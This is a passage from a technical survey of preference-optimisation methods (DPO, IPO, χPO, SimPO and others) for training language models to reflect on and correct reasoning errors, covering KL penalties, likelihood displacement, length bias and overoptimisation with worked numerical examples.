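One published example shows the difference between noticing an error and repairing it. A custodian who works 8 hours a day has 5 days to clean 80 classrooms, each of which takes 15 minutes. The task is to find the average percentage of the workday spent cleaning classrooms. The cleaning takes 20 of the 40 working hours, so the answer is 50%.

The untrained Qwen2-7B-SFT divided the 1,200 minutes of cleaning by the 480 minutes in one working day and got 250%. It wrote that a percentage could not be more than 100 and that there must be a mistake. Then it repeated the calculation, got 250% again, and fell into a loop.

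The version trained with GPT-4o's explanations made the same error, dividing 20 hours by 8. It also noticed that 250% was impossible. It first wrongly identified the multiplication by 100 as the mistake, and its "correct calculation" again came to 250%. After repeating this diagnosis, it went back to the working hours, multiplied 8 by 5 to get 40, and reached 50%.

Both models detected the problem, so detecting it did not depend on the training in this case. It may have helped the trained model abandon a failed repair and try another explanation. The researchers selected this single example, and its impossible percentage made the error unusually easy to notice.

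### What a model may learn from fixed signal phrases

Every chosen text in the correction stage begins with one of 16 fixed phrases, none of which depends on what the error was. The researchers adapted 13 from LEMMA and added three. Some phrases state that there is an error ("The previous step is incorrect"), while others only suggest a check ("Does this make sense?").

The chosen text opens with a signal phrase and the rejected text opens with ordinary working, so a model trained with DPO can widen the margin in implicit reward simply by making the signal phrases more probable. Every context in the second stage ends with a wrong step, so there are no pairs in which the last step is right and the chosen text carries on. The model could therefore learn to express doubt whether or not the last step is right, and only the divergence penalty and the short training would limit this.

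The accuracy results are evidence against the worst version of this, since a model that doubted every step would probably have lost more right answers than it gained. But they do not show that the model learned to recognise errors. The researchers also counted self-corrections in the trained models' answers by searching for the same phrases, so the counts partly measure wording.

Another of their examples shows that a phrase of this kind can mean little. When every option in a multiple-choice question seemed true, the trained model wrote that there must be a mistake. It then called the identity sin(90° − x) = cos x incorrect, gave the same identity as the correction, and chose the right option.

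A natural remedy would be to add contexts in which the steps are correct. The chosen text would then continue the solution, and the rejected text would open with a signal phrase. Half of SRPO's revision loss similarly teaches a model to keep a good answer. The shortcut would disappear altogether if both texts in a pair opened with the same signal phrase and only one contained the right fix, because the gradients for the shared words cancel.

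### Training the answer, critique and revision together

Self-Critique via On-Policy Training (SCOP) scores each part of the process separately instead of using fixed pairs. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the current model writes a solution, several critiques of it, and several revisions after each critique. The reward is 1 for a correct solution and 1 plus a bonus for a correct revision. The reward for a critique is the share of its revisions that are correct, minus 1 if hand-written rules flag the critique as made up. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then updates the model. The critique reward is close to critique utility, but SCOP does not use preference optimisation or train single reasoning steps.

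Training uses fresh samples because a critic can fall behind the model whose answers it judges. When Bao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for three rounds on critiques collected in advance, the third-round critic correctly judged 32.5% of the second-round model's answers but only 24.8% of its own. The later answers may also have been harder to judge.

With SCOP, the same Qwen model's accuracy on MATH problems rose from 71.3% on first attempts to 76.6% after revision. Revision repaired the answers to 11.7% of all problems and damaged 6.4%, which means it corrected 41% of the wrong first answers (the repair rate) and spoiled 9% of the right ones (the damage rate). For DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 57.4%, with a repair rate of 15% and a damage rate of 6%. The paper's main results list higher final accuracies, 78.6% for Qwen and 60.4% for DeepSeek. Without the separate reward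 for critiques, Qwen's average accuracy over four mathematics tests fell from 78.4% to 73.2%.

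## What the divergence penalty does

The divergence penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. Developers rely on it to limit unintended changes, such as a habit of expressing doubt after correct steps. How much it limits them depends on β, the choice of reference model, and which texts are used to calculate it.

### KL divergence and the price of movement

For a context x, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

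KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(c | x) · log[π(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)]

The sum runs over every possible text c. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is asymmetric because it averages over the texts that the policy writes. Suppose the reference model writes two reflections equally often. A policy that writes only the first has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reference model writes only the first and the policy writes both, the divergence is infinite. The policy therefore incurs a mild penalty for dropping something the reference model writes, but a severe one for adding something the reference model would almost never write.

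Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, so each nat of divergence subtracts β from the objective. Suppose a useful reflection has a probability of 1% under the reference model, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other reflection. Always writing it would raise the average reward by 0.99 and the divergence by log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The penalty would be 4.6 at β = 1, far more than the gain, but 0.46 at β = 0.1, which is less than the gain.

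The best policy lies between never moving and moving all the way. By the formula behind DPO, it multiplies the odds of the useful reflection by e^(1/β), which gives

probability = 0.01 · e^(1/β) / (0.01 · e^(1/β) + 0.99)

| β | Probability of the useful reflection | Divergence (nats) | Reward lost to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 | 0.42 |
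| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 | 0.46 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 hardly changes the policy, but lowering it further to 0.2 changes it almost completely. The effect of a given β varies with the scale of the reward, because the policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β. A reward advantage of 10 with β = 1 gives the same policy as an advantage of 1 with β = 0.1.

### Reflections that the reference model never writes

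The best policy multiplies each text's reference probability by a factor, so a reflection with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but they can come very close. If the reference model writes the useful reflection once in a billion attempts, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes it about once in 45,000. Raising that to 50% would require lowering β to about 0.048, which would also weaken the penalty on every other text, including any whose reward is too high.

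An SFT warm-up instead changes the reference model's probability of writing the useful reflection. If imitating good reflections raises that probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes the useful reflection 69% of the time. Yuan and Xie added such a warm-up to DPSDP because off-the-shelf models struggled to reflect on their answers or use feedback.

SuperCorrect uses teacher-written texts, and Reflective Preference Optimization uses hints, to obtain reflections that the model would rarely write unaided. The implicit reward still compares each reflection's probability under the trained model with its probability under the unaided reference model. Raheja and Pochhi note that this reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small.

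### Choosing and replacing the reference model

Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference model. If the pairs came from another model that is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen texts and use that instead, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data. With teacher-written reflections, this step would also serve as a warm-up.

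When training runs in several rounds, the reference model can be replaced with the latest policy after each one. If every round uses the same reward and the same β, and reaches the best policy, then each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(r/β). K rounds therefore give the same policy as one round at β/K. In the example, three rounds at β = 0.5 raise the probability of the useful reflection from 1% to 6.9%, then 36%, then 80%. After five rounds it is 99.6%, the same as after a single round at β = 0.1.

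Replacing the reference model therefore weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model, even if β never changes. This helps when the original model rarely writes good reflections, but it also lets errors in the reward accumulate. In practice, training rounds stop short of the best policy and often use new labels, so the equivalence is only a rough guide.

### Penalties on critiques and on revisions

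The divergence of a whole transcript splits into two parts:

KL(critique and revision) = KL(critique) + average KL(revision, given the critique)

RCO penalises only the divergence of the critiques, because it trains only the critic. Its actor is a separate, fixed model, so the divergence of the revisions given a critique is zero, and the revisions cannot move further in KL than the critiques have. This limit gives some protection, but not against wrong answers, because changing one number in a critique can turn a correct revision into an incorrect one. If the same network writes both critiques and revisions, training it on critiques also changes how it revises, and a penalty on critiques does not measure that change.

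SRPO has one KL term for answering and another for revising, both multiplied by the same β. In their summary experiments, Choi and colleagues set β to 0.01 for SRPO and IPO and to 0.1 for DPO. These values are not on the same scale, because SRPO's reward is a preference probability between 0 and 1. A revision that people always prefer has an advantage of only ½ over copying the first attempt. At β = 0.01, the ideal reviser would still multiply the odds of making that revision rather than copying by e^50, so the penalty hardly restrains it. The real model was probably restrained more by its low learning rate and by low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

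RCO's loss never favours more than a fourfold rise in a critique's probability, however small β is, because Yu and colleagues estimate the normalising constant Z from only four critiques. For a critique with utility U, the estimate includes that critique's own term, so it is at least a quarter of exp(U/β). The target log-ratio, U/β − log Z, therefore cannot exceed log 4.

Suppose a useful critique has a probability of 1% and a utility of 1, while all others have a utility of 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy would make the useful critique about 100 times as likely and each of the others about 220 times less likely. But four samples miss the useful critique 96% of the time, and the training target then leaves the probability of each sampled critique unchanged. Missing it matters little at β = 0.5, because the best policy would lower the probabilities of the others by only 6%. Yu and colleagues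 acknowledge that four critiques may be too few for a good estimate.

DPSDP shows that a stated β can fail to indicate how strong the penalty is. In its theorem, β shrinks as the data grow, roughly halving when the data increase fourfold. Yuan and Xie say the customary β of about 0.1 may be much larger than the theorem suggests. Since only the ratio of value to β matters, they kept β and raised the value assigned to successful texts so far that the target preference became 100%, which turns their graded loss into the ordinary DPO loss. In theory, this is the same as letting β go to zero.

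### Why certain preferences cancel the penalty

The same problem affects DPO in general. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a text that people always prefer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward must then be infinite, so the best policy never writes the losing text, whatever the value of β. Even if the true preference is only 80%, a handful of comparisons may all favour the same text. Most reflection pairs have only one label, so their recorded preferences look certain.

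In practice, a network fits many pairs with shared parameters and developers stop training early, so the probabilities of the losing texts do not reach zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF may resist the problem better than DPO because its reward model underfits. An underfitted reward model assigns finite rewards to texts that always win, so the penalty can still limit how far the trained model moves from the reference model.

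"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" describes a general objective that covers both RLHF and DPO. The policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus β · KL, where p is the probability that its text beats a text from the data and Ψ is a function that never decreases. Choosing Ψ(p) = log[p/(1 − p)] gives their shared goal when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. This function has no upper limit. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to it, while raising p from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4.

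Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead. The reward then stays between 0 and 1, so the penalty keeps some force even when every label is certain. For one pair, the loss is

loss = (log-ratio of chosen text − log-ratio of rejected text − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, the target gap is 5, and like RCO's squared loss, this one penalises overshooting.

IPO's fixed target can leave the rejected text more probable than the chosen one, even when the model fits the target perfectly. Chen and colleagues show that this happens when the reference model favours the rejected text by more than 1/(2β) log units. If the reference model favours a bad critique by 10 log units, for example, β must be below 0.05 for a perfect fit to make the better critique more probable.

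### Texts outside the training pairs

Reinforcement learning with PPO calculates the penalty on texts that the policy has just written. Offline DPO and IPO use only the texts in their fixed pairs, so they can miss movement elsewhere. Suppose the reference model writes critiques A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the training data contain one pair, with A chosen over B. Consider two policies:

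| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 1.95% | 20.05% | 0.46 |
| Second | 4% | 0.1% | 95.9% | 1.41 |

Both models make A 40 times as probable as B, so they have the same DPO loss. The second has moved three times as far from the reference model, and nearly all of that movement is towards a critique that appears in no preference pair.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a model can minimise the IPO loss and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference model. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two texts in a pair but not their total, so the remaining probability can go to a third text that the reference model never writes. IPO's bounded target therefore doesn't limit the probability of texts outside the pairs.

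One remedy is to add an explicit penalty. Raheja and Pochhi describe Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which combines the DPO loss on fixed pairs with a KL term calculated on new texts sampled from the policy. The KL term needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to these texts, so the texts don't need labels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar method, SPO, which applies a KL term to the model's whole output distribution.

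Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which trains on freshly sampled pairs, can approximately follow the gradient of the true goal, reward minus β · KL, if the pairs come from a particular mixture of distributions built from the current policy and the reference model. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the implicit reward fits them badly.

### The argument that KL is too weak

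Overoptimisation occurs when a model's score under the learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this, even with a well-chosen β.

1. The training pairs come from the reference model. The learned reward can be accurate on average for texts that this model tends to write and still be badly wrong about rare ones.
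2. When the policy moves, the error can grow with its *coverage coefficient*, the average of π/π_ref over the texts that the policy writes. A high coefficient means that the policy relies on texts that the data hardly cover.
3. KL averages the *logarithm* of the same ratio, so it can stay small while the coefficient is huge. A policy that raises one text from one in a million to 10% moves by only about 1.1 nats, but its coefficient is about 10,000.
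4. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can raise a text's probability by a factor of up to about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 22,000.

When β is small, the policy can exploit errors in the reward for rare texts with little penalty. A larger β would prevent this, but it would also stop the policy from learning much from the accurate part of the reward.

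Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with four possible texts. In one version, the reference model writes a safe text, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. It writes two rare texts 0.5% of the time each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The remaining 49% of the time, it writes a fourth text with a reward of 0. The learner knows all this except which rare text has the reward of 1. In 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare text appears, and the learner may then settle on the wrong one.

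If it does, DPO at β = 0.1 writes the worthless rare text 60% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. Tuning β helps here, since the best value, about 0.22, raises the average reward to 0.42. In a harder construction, DPO provably does badly at every β.

Their remedy, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. With z = π_θ(c | x)/π_ref(c | x), it replaces log z with z + log z. This adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient up to constants. A text's probability can then rise by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β instead of e^(R/β), or about 11 instead of 22,000. In the example, χPO at β = 0.1 writes the worthless text 3% of the time and earns 0.47. The researchers prove that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well, and that another proposed remedy, adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, fails on their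 construction.

The first three premises are mathematically sound, but the second describes a worst case. Whether real training comes close to it depends on how the network generalises to rare texts, and the example makes generalising as hard as possible by allowing only two reward functions, which fit the data equally well. The proof for χPO also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best policy. The experiments compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, not on reasoning or critiques.

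Later theory complicates the χPO argument without refuting it. A stronger penalty alone would not fix the failures that Gopalan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found when the network cannot represent the best policy. Shi and colleagues also judge every method by reward minus β · KL, while Huang, Zhan and colleagues judge by reward alone. Someone who values staying close to the reference model for its own sake, perhaps to preserve its other abilities, may accept the first standard, but the χPO argument is more of a concern for anyone who uses the penalty only to guard against a faulty reward.

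### Other divergences

*f*-DPO, introduced in *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), extends DPO to a family of divergences. Each divergence is the average of f(z) over the reference model's texts, where f is a convex function and z is the trained model's probability for a text divided by the reference model's. The implicit reward becomes β · f′(z), where f′ is the derivative of f, and the rest of the DPO loss stays the same. The ordinary penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference model's texts.

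The table compares three penalties for a chosen text that has become 7.4 times as likely and a rejected text that has become one-twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are divided by β and omit constants.

| Penalty | Function of z | Chosen text | Rejected text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log z | 2.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| Reverse KL and χ² (χPO) | z + log z | 9.4 | −3.0 | 12.3 |
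| Forward KL | −1/z | −0.1 | −20.1 | 20.0 |

When the same change in probabilities produces a wider gap between the chosen and rejected texts, the pair reaches a given loss sooner and has less influence on later training. χPO widens the gap through the chosen text, so it mainly restrains large increases in probability. It treats a fall in the rejected text's probability almost exactly as DPO does. Forward KL reacts mostly to that fall, so it restrains the policy from making texts that the reference model would write very unlikely.

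*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, because it concentrates probability on a few high-reward responses, and forward KL as mode-covering, because it spreads probability over all plausible responses. In the experiments in *Beyond Reverse KL*, reverse KL usually gave the best alignment with preferences but made the output less diverse, and other divergences could trade some alignment for more diversity. Diversity may matter more for critiques than for final answers, because a trainer who samples several critiques of the same attempt needs them to differ.

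### Training without a reference model

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model altogether. It uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and adds a target margin γ:

loss = −log σ((β/|c⁺|) · log π_θ(c⁺ | x) − (β/|c⁻|) · log π_θ(c⁻ | x) − γ)

Here |c| is the number of tokens in a critique. Suppose a chosen critique has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and a rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −24. The rejected critique is far more probable as a whole, but the chosen one has the higher average per token, −1.0 against −1.2. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that SimPO's rewards rank texts in the same order as the model's likelihood during generation, while DPO's often do not.

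*MDPO* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning that builds on SimPO, explains that SimPO's β only scales the difference in reward. It is not a divergence penalty. The SimPO researchers found that β = 10 worked better in some settings, including one with Llama-3-Instruct, but this does not mean that a strong penalty helped. The loss does not measure how far the policy has moved, so the learning rate and the length of training have to limit that movement. Dropping the reference model saves less memory than it might seem, because DPO can calculate the reference probabilities in a separate pass, although most implementations do not.

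### Measured effects of β on reflection

No published experiment seems to have varied β on the same set of reflection or critique pairs, or compared a fixed reference model with a replaced one on such pairs. The closest evidence comes from Choi and colleagues, who tried a range of learning rates and β values for IPO on a summarisation task and noticed little effect on performance. They do not give the scores for each setting.

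The usual value of 0.1 is therefore a convention from general preference training. An experiment on reflection would need to report repair and damage rates at each β, because a looser penalty could raise both and leave accuracy unchanged. The results would probably also vary between models. In the worked example, β = 0.2 is low enough to make a reflection common if the reference model writes it 1% of the time, but if the reference model writes it one time in a billion, even β = 0.1 leaves it very rare.

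## How the training loss goes wrong

The DPO loss can fall while the model gets worse at writing. The loss compares two texts and doesn't directly limit anything else, so training can make the model less likely to produce good texts, lengthen its output or, in extreme cases, reduce it to one repeated word. The experiments in this section used chat, summaries, refusals, mathematical solutions, financial documents and driving decisions rather than reflection pairs. These problems come from the loss itself, so they could also affect reflections, but we can only infer how large the effect would be.

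### Likelihood displacement

In the earlier worked case with β = 0.1, the log-ratios were +2 for the chosen critique and −3 for the rejected one. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47. But with these log-ratios, the policy is about 148 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen critique and about 22,000 times less likely to write the rejected one. The lost probability must go to other texts, and the loss does not control which ones.

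Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and showed that the harm depends on which texts gain probability. In their simplest experiment, the model said in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned it on the preferred words and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this did no harm because the probability went to variants such as "yes".

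A language model picks the next word by comparing its hidden state, a vector that summarises the context, with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. Training on a preference pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words have similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

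For longer texts, the hidden states along the way matter too. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states over the chosen text and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A high score means that lowering the rejected text's probability also tends to lower the chosen text's. Razin and colleagues trained models on separate groups of 512 chat pairs, ranging from low-scoring to high-scoring. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen texts fell in probability, though in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen texts became more probable. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict how far the chosen texts' probability fell.

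In the most worrying result, training two models solely to prefer refusals made them refuse unsafe requests less often. The researchers sampled two answers to each request and used the pairs for DPO. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

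### Why similar reflections are at risk

When one model writes several reflections on the same attempt, they often share an opening, a diagnosis and much of their wording. The shared opening does not affect the update, but words that both reflections in a pair use later can cause problems.

Suppose a chosen and a rejected reflection first differ in one number and then continue with the same word. The model gives that word a probability of 90% in the chosen reflection and 60% in the rejected one. The upward push on the word's score is proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the two hidden states are nearly the same, the larger downward push lowers the word's probability in both reflections, even though the word has nothing to do with the chosen reflection's quality.

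The judge-labelled pairs in *ReflectEvo* resemble the pairs of refusals, because both reflections in each pair had led to a correct revision. If both reflections correctly identify the multiplication as the error in the pencil problem, training could move probability to a reflection in which the multiplication is treated as correct. The refusal experiment makes this plausible, but we can't tell from it how often this happens.

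One remedy is to filter the pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less. A reflection dataset might be too small after losing 85% of its pairs, and sampling more varied reflections from the start could take fewer resources.

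*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity in different ways. Edit distance did not predict displacement in the chat data, so a trainer who filters reflections by shared wording may discard the wrong pairs.

### Does the loss make displacement inevitable?

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, connect displacement to the divergence penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to an optimisation problem in which the penalty covers only the texts in the training pairs. If some other text has at least as high a reward, every solution to that problem gives the chosen and rejected texts at most 1/e, or about 37%, of their reference probabilities. This limit comes from the function t log t,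 which generates the KL divergence and has its minimum at t = 1/e. They therefore recommend functions with a minimum at 1 or above.

Under this criterion, the proof shows only that the DPO loss permits displacement. The function t log t − t + 1 generates the same KL divergence and the same DPO loss, but its minimum is at t = 1.

The SquaredPO loss may help reduce displacement. It uses the function (log t)²/2, so the implicit reward becomes β(log z)/z, where z is the policy's probability for a text divided by the reference model's. At β = 0.1, a rejected text with log z = −3 adds about 6.0 to the margin, compared with 0.3 under DPO. The loss is therefore nearly zero before the rejected text's probability has fallen far. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

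Some reported cases of likelihood displacement are milder than the name suggests. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, describes a chosen reward that rose early in DPO training and then declined, but ended near +2, so the chosen texts were still more probable than under the reference model. This would not count as displacement under Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the start of training with the end.

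### Holding up the chosen text

DPO-Positive, from *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues (2024), adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen text becomes less probable than under the reference model. It subtracts

β · λ · max(0, log[π_ref(c⁺ | x) / π_θ(c⁺ | x)])

from the margin, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5, the log-ratios +2 and −3 still give a loss of 0.47, but −5 and −10 now give a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.13. The two cases no longer look alike.

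Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, instead add a term that always rewards a more probable chosen text:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π_θ(c⁺ | x) / |c⁺|

The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-70B-chat, a much larger model than most in this field. For each GSM8K training problem, the model wrote 30 solutions, and the researchers paired correct ones with incorrect ones. They set α to 1 and β to 0.1. In later rounds, they repeated the process with solutions from the newly trained model.

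| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round, twice the pairs | 74.8 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, two rounds | 78.0 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, four rounds | 81.6 |

The added term raised accuracy by 11.3 points over DPO on the same pairs. The chosen solutions became less probable during training with DPO alone, but more probable with the added term. SFT alone made the chosen solutions more probable, but it raised the probability of the rejected ones almost as much. The combined loss beat SFT by 7.9 points, so imitating correct solutions does not explain the whole gain.

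For a 250-token reflection with α = 1, the added term pushes up the log-probability of each chosen token with a weight of 1/250, or 0.004. The DPO term's weight starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, more than twelve times as large, and falls to 0.004 only when the margin reaches about 3.2. The added term therefore acts as a restraint mostly late in training, and a trainer who stops early may see little benefit from it. Its weight per token is larger for shorter reflections.

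The pairs contained whole solutions, so the experiment doesn't establish the same gain for reflections. The remedy may also suit mathematics particularly well. As *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* points out, few responses to a mathematical problem are correct, so any probability the preferred response loses is likely to go to a wrong one. Results on chat are mixed. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), adding an SFT term to DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval from 91.7% to 93.5%, but lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 94.7% to 92.2% and an OLMo model's from 79.6% to 66.5%.

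Keeping the probability of the chosen texts steady does not protect a model's other abilities either. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about financial filings, using DPO with an SFT term. Over eight runs, the probability of the chosen texts barely changed, and more than 96% of the margin came from the rejected texts becoming less probable. Accuracy at extracting facts fell by 0.6 points, which was no meaningful change by Yuan's test, and accuracy at writing structured tool calls fell by 3.5 points. Accuracy fell by 30 points on a task that required the model to answer with one of five labels.

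Most of the training pairs favoured long analytical answers. Yuan suggests that tasks with a very different format suffer most, but three tasks are too few to test this. Training on long reflections could conceivably damage short PASS or FAIL verdicts in the same way. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so it's unknown whether the term reduced the damage.

### Small shifts add up over long texts

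The implicit reward sums log-ratios over tokens, so it depends on length. If each token becomes 2% more probable, its log-ratio rises by about 0.02. Over a 250-token reflection, this adds 5 to the sum and, at β = 0.1, raises the reward by 0.5, which equals the whole margin in the worked case. Over a 50-token reflection, the same shift raises the reward by only 0.1. If the chosen reflection is the longer one, a slight rise in every token's probability therefore widens the margin without teaching the model anything about diagnosis.

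Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how training changed answer length in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The chosen answers in their dialogue data averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. The trained model nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and reached nearly that length within the first tenth of an epoch. Smaller values of β led to longer answers.

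Length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward on answers that the trained model wrote itself. On the training data, the reward had little or no correlation with length, so checking it there would not have revealed the problem.

The remedy of Park and colleagues is to subtract a cost of α per token from the reward before deriving the loss, which becomes

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, c⁺) − r̂(x, c⁻) + α(|c⁺| − |c⁻|))

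Suppose α = 0.01, the chosen reflection has 250 tokens and the rejected one has 150. The extra term is +1, so the pair's weight at the start of training drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If the shorter reflection is chosen instead, the weight rises to 0.73. Pairs in which the chosen reflection is shorter therefore have the most influence.

With this term, answers stayed close to their original length. At the same average length, win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, but this bias is unlikely to explain the gain because the average lengths were equal. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a different correction shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

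Another option is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes this form of DPO with β = 5, which is equivalent to a β of 0.02 in ordinary DPO for a 250-token text and 0.1 for a 50-token text. Normalisation removes the reward for length alone, but it makes the effective β depend on length, and the loss no longer corresponds exactly to a single KL penalty.

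Normalisation seems to do little harm to chat performance. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* compares ordinary DPO with a normalised version that also has a term to keep the trained model near the reference model. On AlpacaEval, the normalised version scored 0.4 points lower on two models and 1.6 points higher on a third.

A long reflection can be a good one, since checking every step takes words. When revisions can be checked, a trainer can compare repair rates at equal length to find out whether the extra words help. The danger is greater when a judge labels the pairs. The meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* favoured long judgements, and DPO could amplify such a bias well beyond its level in the pairs.

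### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Overoptimisation first became familiar in RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and measured how the gold score changed as a policy optimised the second model's score. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but that may not prevent overoptimisation.

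In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models' KL divergence from the reference model grew, their win rates first rose and then fell.

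The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF also fitted these results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it is

gain = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The exact shape shouldn't be taken too seriously, because a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

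With small β, models often did best after a quarter of the first epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of decline almost immediately. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline, which gives some support to IPO's bounded target. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not eliminate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

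This happens partly because the loss does not stop probability from moving to texts outside the pairs. Contradictory labels, which noisy outcomes can easily produce, don't prevent this either. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and the data contain both A over B and B over A, the loss is lowest whenever the two stay equally probable, even if the policy hardly ever writes either.

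Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with win rate. Yuan cites Pollanen (2026), who varied β on logic tasks with a Llama model and found that a larger margin was associated with worse reasoning (correlation −0.91).

These experiments also suggest that likelihood displacement is not always harmful. Win rates at first rose as the chosen summaries became less probable, and declined only after their probability had fallen further. Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall is expected when the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the chosen texts, because any change to that model tends to make them less probable. A post has many good summaries, so a model can become less likely to write the chosen ones and still improve. This may not hold for a reflection that must name one particular error.

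The practical remedy for reflections is to test checkpoints on what the reflections are meant to achieve. If a program can check the revised answers, measuring repair and damage rates several times within the first epoch would show when performance peaks, which the loss would not show.

### When the vocabulary collapses

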